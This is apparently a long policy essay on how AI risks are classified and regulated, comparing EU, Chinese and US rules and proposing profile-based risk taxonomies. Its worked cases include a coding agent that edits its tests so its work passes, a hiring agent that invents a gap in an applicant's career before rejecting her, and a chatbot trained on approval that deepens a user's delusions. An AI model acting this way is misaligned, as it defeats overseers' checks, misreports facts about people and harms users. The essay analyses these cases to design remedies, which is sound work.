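The Switch is a yes-or-no definition. In 2020 the IEEE, an association of engineers, limited one of its standards to computer-controlled systems that can make decisions by independent inference and adapt to their context. Such a definition is easy to remember and explain, but it is coarse. It excludes a fixed formula used to reject tenants, because the formula doesn't adapt, but includes a spam filter that learns from its mistakes. Mökander and colleagues think a Switch works only as a first step, followed by closer scrutiny of the systems that need it.

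The Ladder sorts uses by how much harm they could do. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, from applications that need no special measures to those the state should ban. In between, the requirements on companies would rise from disclosing information, to getting approval before use, to giving inspectors a live connection to the system. Because the levels depend on harm rather than technology, they should last longer than a technical definition. However, the person who assesses the risk in advance often works for the company and will have more paperwork if they rate it as high. A Ladder also ranks uses only by the amount of harm. A biased hospital score and a model that helps fraudsters might be equally harmful, but they need different rules.

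The Matrix uses several dimensions at once. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a scheme from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, with five: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. A law of this type could treat a language model that advises patients differently from the same model writing advertisements. The cost is complexity. Five dimensions with only four options each give

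4⁵ = 1,024

combinations, and no legislature will write a rule for every one.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a single law with different rules for different uses. It broadly defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Chatbots and systems that generate content have to meet transparency rules. The Act imposes few duties on most other systems.

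Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risk and reduce it. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that risk management works differently in the two parts of the Act. This makes sense because the developer of a hiring tool knows its purpose and can work out what might go wrong, while the developer of a language model has to start from what the model can do, since it can't know every way customers will use it.

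In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The transparency rules kept their date of 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes, although developers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking synthetic content.

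A new ban also took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator can fall under the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system allows for different levels of autonomy and so includes them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because of its use, while an agent that writes ordinary business software generally isn't. The general-purpose rules may apply to the model inside either agent. Uuk and colleagues quote a passage of the Act's preamble that lists a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. But systemic risk means large-scale damage, so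 a coding agent that deletes one customer's database could fall outside both the high-risk rules and the rules on systemic risk.

The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that determine which independent inspectors may assess which systems. Some codes refer to a product or use and others to a technology, so the list is a small Matrix. The codes also overlap, because the one that mentions agents is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, but most agents run on general-purpose models, which have their own code.

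Zanotti and colleagues object that the Act relies on risk throughout but lacks an adequate concept of it. In June 2023, legislators added a definition that combines the probability of harm with its severity. Zanotti and colleagues think this is too thin to guide assessment or prevention, because it doesn't separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They also cite other scholars' complaint that the Act treats medical devices as high-risk however people use them, while a smartwatch with similar dangers may not be classed as high-risk because it counts as a lifestyle gadget.

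This criticism applies most clearly to the list of high-risk uses. The same duties apply to a hiring tool whether one bakery or 5,000 employers use it, although a fault in the popular tool could shut some people out of work altogether. A defender can reply that the Act requires the European Commission to consider how many people a use could affect, and how vulnerable they are, before adding it to the list. Once a use is listed, a company mainly has to check whether its product fits the description. That makes the law less accurate but easier to apply, although companies still need some help. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

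### China and the United States

China has no general AI law, and its regulators have instead written separate rules for different types of service. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and let users switch off personalised recommendations. In 2023, rules on synthetic media required labels on content that could mislead people, and rules on public generative AI services made providers responsible for their training data and output. China has since issued rules for human-like chatbots. A draft from December 2025 required providers to intervene when users showed signs of emotional dependence, and to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. Rules like these fit the case of the man with the coded messages better than a rule against false content, because they cover how a chatbot interacts with a user over a long period.

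Writing a separate rule for each service lets regulators act quickly and set precise duties. But an app that both recommends and generates videos would have to follow several sets of rules. A new kind of product may have no specific rules until a regulator notices it. A Chinese job applicant scored by software would have to rely on yet another law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which lets people refuse important decisions made by automated means alone.

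American states have also divided the subject. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it in decisions such as hiring. Rules from California's privacy regulator require businesses to give people notice of important automated decisions and often a chance to opt out or appeal. Businesses must comply from January 2027. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. This law defines frontier models partly by how much computing went into training them, so it doesn't apply to a hospital score.

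In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing advisers to work with Congress on legislation that would override state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order can't repeal those laws by itself.

The White House has meanwhile provided for its own voluntary framework for frontier models. Its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the think tank IAPS, the framework will let the government assess whether a model is a "covered frontier model", access it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do, and help choose those partners.

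Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have made this compulsory without statutory authority. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the government let it release the model widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, other companies will treat a request as an order, so the framework is voluntary in name only. That is a reasonable inference from OpenAI's behaviour, though one company's cooperation doesn't show what the government would do to a developer that refused.

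The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may share their models with foreign governments. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described federal policy as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A secret scope fails the test of simplicity because developers can't look up whether the rules apply to them. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their tests secret but publish a threshold for review, as they already do with processor speed in export rules for chips.

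### Which duties suit which systems?

Whether one law could cover all AI systems depends partly on which duties it imposes, since some make sense for every kind of system and others for only one or two.

| Duty | Predictive systems | Generative models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
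| Appeal to a person | Yes | Rarely | If they make decisions about people |
| Labels on generated content | No | Yes | On what they write |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Rarely | For the most capable | For the most capable |
| Limits on permissions | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |

Companies can report an incident before anyone knows its cause, so one reporting duty can cover very different systems. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US policy at LawAI, a legal research institute, says that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious cases.

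But somebody first has to notice the incident. A missing database is obvious, whereas bias in a score may show up only in large numbers. Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 500 applicants from one group and 50 of 500 from another, or 12% and 10%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is

√(0.11 × 0.89 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2 percentage points

so this gap could easily be chance. If 100 such employers used the same software and had the same gap when they pooled their results, the standard error would be only 0.2 points, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. A reporting law that covered only obvious accidents would miss this bias, so it should require some companies to submit statistics too.

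Documentation is useful for every kind of system, but each kind needs different contents. A single line stating that the hospital score predicted cost would have warned a careful buyer. The developer of a language model should record how it trained and tested the model. For an agent, an inspector also needs a list of the accounts and tools the agent can use and a log of its actions.

Liability requires no theory of AI either, because a court can make a company pay after the harm is done, but it still matters what counts as harm. The EU's revised product-liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and allow compensation for medically recognised psychological damage. A man whose delusions grew worse because of a defective chatbot might therefore have a claim. Someone who lost a job because of biased software would need to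 use equality law, because the product rules don't cover discrimination by itself.

Liability also works poorly for very large disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion creates a one-in-a-thousand risk of $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is only $10 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A government worried about such disasters would do better to require tests before release.

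Rules on reporting, documentation and liability suit all AI systems, but they also suit aircraft and medicines. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to treat AI like other risky products, but we learn little about whether AI risks form a category of their own.

The remaining duties depend on what a system does. A right of appeal makes sense only if there is a decision to appeal against. Labels help people who might mistake generated content for something else, but one would not have helped the man with the coded messages, who knew he was talking to a chatbot. Nobody needs to test whether a program that predicts loan defaults can help design a weapon. Requiring approval before an agent deletes data could prevent losses. The AI Act's closest rule is its duty of human oversight, which applies only to high-risk systems.

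A legislature could put all these duties in one statute, as the EU has done with many of them. The chapters would share definitions and perhaps a regulator, but an insurer and the developer of a frontier model would still have to follow mostly different rules, as they would under separate statutes.

### The hiring agent under EU law

Several of these duties apply to the hiring agent at once. The table lists the main EU rules for an agent that a private employer uses.

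| What happens | Main rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model runs the agent | AI Act duties on the model's developer | In force |
| The agent ranks applicants | AI Act high-risk duties, including accuracy, logs and human oversight | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| The agent writes letters | AI Act duty to mark synthetic text in a form that software can detect | In force |
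| The agent rejects people without human involvement | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force |
| The rejections disadvantage women or an ethnic minority | Equality law | In force |

The applicant most needs protection at the ranking step, and the EU has postponed the main AI rules for that step. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses whose duties were postponed to December 2027.

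Until then, the applicant's best protection against the software may be the GDPR. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents, but the employer must then usually let the applicant contest the decision and have a person review it. (The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they were still under negotiation when the AI amendments passed.)

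An employer might try to avoid this right by having a manager approve every rejection. That may not work if the manager merely clicks "approve", because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If the manager actually decides, the GDPR right no longer applies. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the rejected applicant will instead have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. She might learn that the agent had invented a gap in her career, and could demand that the employer correct its data, but the AI Act would give her no right to make the employer reconsider her.

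The timetable leaves another gap. If a hiring system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many vendors change their software often, so the exemption may be short, but it still gives them a reason to launch early and describe later changes as minor.

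An employer may tell a general-purpose agent to screen job applications instead of buying one made for hiring. Because this gives the agent a new, high-risk purpose, the employer can become its "provider" under the Act and take on a developer's duties. The original provider must then supply documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a restriction in the terms of use could leave a small employer responsible for an agent that it can't properly inspect.

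One amendment should make bias easier to find. An auditor needs data on ethnicity to compare how the agent treats different ethnic groups, but EU law restricts the use of such data. The amended Act lets companies use it to detect and correct bias when other data isn't enough, under strict safeguards. This permission now covers employers as well as developers, and extends beyond high-risk systems.

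Two agents that treat applicants identically can have different regulators, because supervision depends on who built them. If one company developed both the agent and its model, the European Commission's AI Office alone supervises that company under the Act. If a human-resources firm built the agent on someone else's model, a national authority supervises the firm and the Commission supervises the model's developer. In both cases, a national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the agent, and data-protection and equality bodies keep their own powers.

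### One regulator or many?

Few people know how to test advanced models, and AI companies can usually pay them more than governments can. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, who said that federal officials had begun to restrict models without hiring the experts the work requires. If the American government struggles to staff one team, the 27 EU countries will probably struggle to staff one each. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because national authorities were late, which is some evidence of this. It isn't conclusive, because the technical standards were late too, and a single regulator would also have had to wait for those.

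A single regulator is also more likely to notice when one faulty model causes problems in several sectors. The EU gives a similar reason for expanding the AI Office's role. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models, so it can look at a model together with the products the same company builds on it.

Sector regulators have the advantage of knowing how hospitals or banks work, and they can often act under existing law. An equality body, for example, can investigate unfair hiring without an AI statute. But regulators' knowledge of a sector doesn't guarantee that they will find problems. Outside researchers discovered the bias in the hospital score.

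The EU has left some AI oversight to individual sectors. The AI Office's exclusive role does not extend to critical infrastructure, courts, or certain systems that police forces and financial institutions provide. Hiring is not among the exceptions. The 2026 amendments also move AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028 to give a similar level of protection. A factory inspector will then be able to check a robot's software and moving parts under one set of rules.

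The EU keeps a general AI law alongside these sector laws because it considers some risks inherent to AI systems, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. These risks are real, but they apply much more to large trained models than to a simple four-variable score, which the Act may also cover. A regulator with expertise in large trained models would be easier to justify than one responsible for everything that meets the definition of AI.

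Concentrating authority has its own dangers. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve one company's model in secret while holding back a competitor's. Secrecy and the lack of clear legal limits cause much of that danger, so adding agencies would not necessarily remove it. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, must publish its decisions against companies, which can challenge them at the Court of Justice.

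Having many agencies also doesn't ensure that the most knowledgeable one takes the lead. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the June order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The departments with much of the government's technical expertise have only a consulting role.

A sensible division of responsibility would depend on where a problem can be fixed. One well-staffed office could test general-purpose models and collect incident reports from every sector. Authorities that know employment or medicine could handle decisions about job applicants and patients, with the power to make an employer or a hospital reconsider. The office and these authorities would have to share their findings. The amended AI Act has a version of this arrangement. A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can ask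 the office to investigate. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if thousands of businesses depend on the same faulty model.

The EU's rules may eventually provide better evidence on this question. Similar hiring agents will have different regulators depending on who built them, so researchers could compare how quickly the AI Office and the national authorities find faults and get them corrected. Companies with their own models tend to be larger and richer than those that buy them, and researchers would have to account for that.

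## What would a principled taxonomy look like?

Designers of an AI risk taxonomy should first state its purpose, as Brigandt recommends for categories in general. A taxonomy that suits one user might be useless to another. For example, a regulator deciding who should supervise a hiring agent needs to know who built it, while an engineer trying to repair the agent needs to know which step went wrong.

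### Starting with the purpose

People choosing a fix need categories that group problems with the same fix. Researchers can use broader categories, because one method may detect problems that need different fixes. Blame depends on who made a decision and what they knew, which may have little to do with the mechanism behind the problem.

Several taxonomies can coexist because they serve different purposes, but legal duties usually require a single classification. Under the EU's AI Act, the type of harm determines whether a company has two, ten or fifteen days to report a serious incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* argues that lawmakers eventually have to reconcile conflicting definitions because definitions create obligations.

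A ranking of risks depends partly on how broad its categories are. Suppose that in one year biased software harms 300 job applicants, 300 borrowers and 300 patients, while AI-assisted fraud harms 400 people. If all bias is one category, it ranks first with 900 victims. If hiring, lending and health care are separate categories, fraud ranks first, although the facts are the same. Konisky likewise reports that differences in the design of comparative risk assessments profoundly affect their rankings.

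*Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) concludes that nobody can define risk categories without making value choices. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) draws four criteria from that paper: categories should be logically consistent, fit the way the organisation works, be fair, and allow for the limits and biases of human thinking.

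For AI, the first criterion would rule out a list containing "bias", "chatbots" and "harm after release", since one case could belong to all three. The second favours categories that match somebody's responsibilities. A list with ten categories for harms to companies and one for harms to patients would probably be unfair. A list of 200 categories would be too long to rank sensibly. People also tend to create more categories for the subjects they know best, so language models might get twenty and older scoring systems only one.

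No set of categories is right for every use, because different organisations can act at different points between a risk's cause and its harm. An environmental agency could classify air pollution by activity (running power plants), by pollutant (sulphur oxides), by exposure (breathing outdoor air) or by effect (lung cancer). Classifying by activity would suit an energy regulator, which can act on power plants, and classifying by effect would suit a cancer hospital, which can treat tumours. Lundberg and Willis point out that the US Department of Homeland Security classifies risks by city in one programme, by economic sector in another and by hazard in its national planning.

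Morgan and colleagues suggest that most organisations start with what enters the environment, or with the event that sets off the harm, and then adjust the categories for other considerations. They would also like the same risks ranked under several sets of categories. They doubt agencies have the resources or patience for this, but think other groups might. A university could repeat a regulator's ranking of AI risks with bias as one category and then as three, and report which conclusions changed.

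Even a good ranking of risks isn't enough for a regulator to decide where to spend money. If $1 million would prevent either 20 cases of bias or 100 frauds, a regulator trying to help the most people should start with fraud, even if bias harms more people overall.

### Exclusive categories, hierarchies and profiles

The simplest design puts every case in exactly one category. The counts then add up to the total, and a company can tell which reporting deadline applies. But the case of the man with the coded messages could fit in several. A rule such as "file each case under its most serious harm" would settle where his case goes but discard everything else about it. Broader categories have fewer borderline cases but convey less. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats it as unresolved whether categories can be exclusive and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative.

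A hierarchy puts narrow categories inside broad ones. Rao and colleagues describe a widely used example from DeepMind, with six groups and 21 subcategories. Someone who knows little about an incident can choose a group, and a colleague can add the subcategory later. But the first division largely determines which cases are near each other. If cases are first divided by type of harm, the hospital score and the coding agent will be far apart, as they are in the MIT repository's domains. If they are first divided by mechanism, a hospital looking for every threat to patients will have to search the whole hierarchy.

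A profile labels each case separately on several dimensions, much as HiTOP gives a psychiatric patient several scores. People can then group cases by whichever dimension they need. A profile can also record uncertainty. One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database marks each label as "known" or "potential". This would help to separate the hospital score case, where researchers confirmed the cause by experiment, from the chatbot case, where the proposed cause is only likely.

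A profile is meant to let one description serve many decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration has to compare risks from products as different as food and medical devices. The National Academies' *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011) proposes describing them all with a common set of attributes. The framework is meant to be as general as possible and to supplement other information about risk. An AI taxonomy could work the same way, with specialists adding details that only they need.

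### Seven dimensions of catastrophic risk

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) has already profiled six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control over AI, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The table gives Chin's seven dimensions and the labels for gradual loss of control, which resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

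| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or unintentional harm | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeding at something harmful, or failing at something useful | Variable |
| Entity | Harm from humans, AI or both | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Several |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Non-linear |
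| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders | Those involved |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | Variable |

Chin links many of the labels to general remedies. For deliberate harm, companies can check who their customers are. For non-linear risks, safety engineers can use methods that examine how the parts of a system interact.

These remedies are often too general to suffice. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks have the same labels on six of the seven dimensions, differing only in whether humans have to be involved. Yet screening DNA orders can help prevent an attack with a biological weapon but not a cyberattack. Chin therefore adds a pathway for each risk that traces one scenario step by step from hazard to harm.

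In the pathway for gradual loss of control, AI becomes capable of many kinds of work, and companies adopt it widely. People lose their jobs to it, can no longer afford basic necessities, and lose their autonomy. Intervening at the first step is hard because people want capable AI, so Chin expects most risk management to come later, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

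Chin compares this risk to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when one large sale of financial contracts, followed by selling from high-speed trading algorithms, briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. The crash is good evidence that algorithms can cause sudden trouble after years of gradual adoption, but only weak evidence that people could permanently lose control, because prices recovered in less than half an hour.

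Two people might also assign different labels to the same risk. In the detailed discussion, Chin gives gradual loss of control the labels shown in the table, with competency and order both "variable", but in the paper's summary Chin labels them "competent" and "first-order". The labels for reach are questionable too. Chin defines harm as internalised if it falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, but applies this label to weapons of mass destruction, even though most victims of a biological attack would have had nothing to do with it. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective and that other useful ones may exist.

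### The four cases on five dimensions

The next table illustrates how a profile could work for ordinary AI harms, using five dimensions chosen mainly to help people find remedies. Each column describes one chain of events. In the last column, the hiring agent invents a gap in a qualified applicant's career and then rejects her. If the agent also favoured certain names, that would need a separate column.

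| Dimension | Hospital score | Chatbot and delusion | Coding agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm originates | Developer's choice to predict cost | Developer's training on people's ratings | Programmer's decision to let it edit the tests | Employer's decision to let it reject people unchecked |
| Mechanism | Proxy: cost for illness | Proxy: approval for helpfulness | Proxy: passing tests for working code | False summary lowers the ranking |
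| What it acts through | Staff who use the score | The user's own beliefs | The agent's own actions | The agent's own actions |
| Who is exposed | Patients | The user | The user | Job applicants |
| What breaks the chain | Predict illness instead | Change how it is trained to respond | Put the tests out of its reach | Have a person check before rejection |

The cases group differently on different dimensions:

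- By origin, the hospital score and the chatbot belong together because the trouble starts with the developer. In the other two cases, it starts with whoever set up the agent.
- By mechanism, the hospital score, the chatbot and the coding agent all involve a proxy, and the hiring agent stands alone.
- By what the harm acts through, the two agents form a pair, while the hospital score and the chatbot each stand alone.
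- By exposure, the chatbot and the coding agent harm the person using them. The hospital score and the hiring agent harm people whom somebody else is assessing.
- By remedy, developers have to change the hospital score and the chatbot themselves, while the two agents need different limits or checks around them.

No two cases match on all five dimensions. The hospital score and the chatbot match on three, as do the two agents, while the chatbot and the hiring agent match on none. Someone who saw only the row for mechanism might try to fix the coding agent only by giving it a better target, as the manufacturer did with the hospital score, and leave the agent able to edit its tests.

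In this example, the groups by origin are the same as the groups by remedy. If that were true in general, investigators could choose a type of remedy once they knew where the trouble started. But four cases can't establish this, especially when whoever fills in the table already knows which remedies work. The labels are also debatable. An engineer could reasonably trace the coding agent's behaviour to a developer who rewarded it in training for passing tests, which would move it into the first group by origin.

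### If people disagree about the labels

Disagreement adds up quickly in a profile. If two people agree on each dimension 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five dimensions in only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of cases. The designers could measure the problem by choosing 300 documented incidents, a third each from predictive systems, generative models and agents. Three people who had not helped to design the taxonomy would label every incident separately. The designers would then calculate kappa for each dimension, before the raters discussed their answers, as the researchers behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* did.

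The sample needs to be fairly large. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* checked agreement on only 31 incidents, and its 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.75 to 1.00. With 300 incidents, the interval would be about a third as wide. Raters could usefully be prepared as they were in that project, where two people labelled a pilot set with a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules before the main labelling began.

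The raters should also work without suggested labels. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 for experts labelling 2,285 incidents from the news, but the experts were reviewing and correcting labels suggested by a language model. Two experts who both left a doubtful suggestion unchanged would count as agreeing.

High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on individual labels. When two annotators classified responses to AI incidents for Popchanovska and colleagues, their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 across 32 labels but only 0.17 for one of them, protections against conflicts of interest. A high percentage of matches can also mislead. One model that Zhang and colleagues tested matched the experts on timing in 94% of incidents, yet its F1 score was 0.34, probably because nearly all the incidents happened after release and it seldom recognised the exceptions. It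 matched only 54% of the experts' labels for level of risk.

The designers also need to know why people disagree. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a report by the research organisation RAND, separates three kinds of disagreement: what a hazard includes, what the facts are and how serious the effects are. Better definitions can reduce the first kind and shared evidence can reduce the second, but the third reflects differences in values. In the study of 300 incidents, the designers could give raters news reports alone for half the incidents and a standard fact sheet for the rest. If kappa were much higher with the fact sheets, the main problem would be missing information. If it stayed low, the definitions would probably need work.

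### If the labels don't predict remedies

People could agree perfectly on labels that don't help anyone choose a repair. Researchers can test whether labels help more easily on software than on patients, because they can try every repair on a fresh copy of the same system. They could collect 40 reproducible failures and have raters label them before anyone tries a repair. They would then try four repairs on each failure: changing what the system optimises, rewriting its instructions, restricting its access, and requiring a person's approval. For each of the 160 combinations, they would measure how much the harmful behaviour decreased and whether the repair caused new problems.

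The researchers would use half of the failures to work out which repairs suit which labels, then predict the results for the other half. If a repair that worked on one failure also worked on 70% of the others with the same label, but on only 30% of those with different labels, the label would be useful for choosing repairs. If the figures were 50% and 48%, it would barely help, though it might still be useful for assigning blame.

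The predictions should also be compared with those from a simpler method, such as sorting failures by whether they came from predictive systems, generative models or agents. If the simpler method does equally well, as one did against the diabetes subgroups, the extra dimensions aren't worth adding.

One limitation is that researchers would have to test chatbots on simulated users, since it would be unethical to let a chatbot strengthen a patient's delusions. A fix that worked on simulated users would still need a cautious trial with real people.

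### If new systems fit nowhere

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Risk Taxonomies* recommends a comprehensive and stable set of categories, partly so that an organisation can compare its risks over time. Comprehensiveness and stability can conflict when the technology changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives the example of a taxonomy based on technical methods and designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Such a taxonomy would now put most incidents under "other".

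Researchers could test for this without waiting years. They could apply a 2021 taxonomy, unchanged, to incidents from 2021 and 2026, and compare how many fall under "other". Zhang and colleagues suggest that cases labelled "other" may point to new risks as well as labelling mistakes. If most of those from 2026 involved agents, for example, the taxonomy would probably need a new label or dimension for them.

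A case may also fall outside a taxonomy because the taxonomy was never meant to cover it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* lets its classifiers mark an incident "out of scope", and counts this as correct for a biased hiring tool, because the OWASP taxonomy covers only security weaknesses in language models. The 2021 test would therefore need one label for such cases and another for cases that the taxonomy should cover but can't.

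Raters can force a new kind of case into the nearest existing category, so a taxonomy may no longer work even if its "other" category is small. The researchers should also ask raters how well each label fits and check which pairs of labels they confuse. If raters confuse two labels much more often for the 2026 incidents, the boundary between those labels may be out of date. When the designers revise the taxonomy, they can preserve comparisons over time by labelling one year's incidents under both versions.

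### Is this too complicated?

Officials and the public are unlikely to use a taxonomy with five or seven dimensions. A busy hospital manager wants to know whether a product is safe to buy, and someone harmed by a chatbot wants to know where to complain. A form with many technical questions might also discourage people from reporting incidents.

But not everyone who uses a taxonomy has to see the full profile. Specialists can fill it in, and each user can work from a simpler scheme derived from it. A complaints office could sort cases by who can change the system, and a hospital could sort them by who is exposed. A company drawing up a reporting form could ask what happened and who was hurt, and leave investigators to work out the mechanism.

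Risks can also be simplified statistically. In *Characterizing Homeland Security Risk*, Lundberg (2025) used principal component analysis to reduce the attributes of ten hazards to five composite measures, covering health, economic damage, social damage, dread and the unknown. A version with two measures, one for consequences and one for how people perceive a risk, was easier to use and still captured much of the variation. With only ten hazards, though, some reduction is guaranteed, because nine dimensions can always describe ten points exactly. The measures that capture the most variation may also be poor guides to choosing remedies, since two AI failures could do the same amount of damage and frighten people equally but need different remedies.

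Simple schemes can also conceal disagreement. In a progress report on their ranking methods, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argue that decision makers need more than the final ranking. They recommend a "thick description" of where people agreed and disagreed, and of which risks are likely to cause problems. A public label for an AI incident could likewise link to the full profile.

Someone still has to choose the simple scheme, and the choice can favour particular interests. A company whose chatbot helped a fraudster might prefer a scheme that classifies the case as "misuse by customers", while the victim might prefer one based on whether the company could have prevented the fraud. If the regulator publishes both the profile and the rule for turning it into a simple label, the victim can at least check what the label leaves out.
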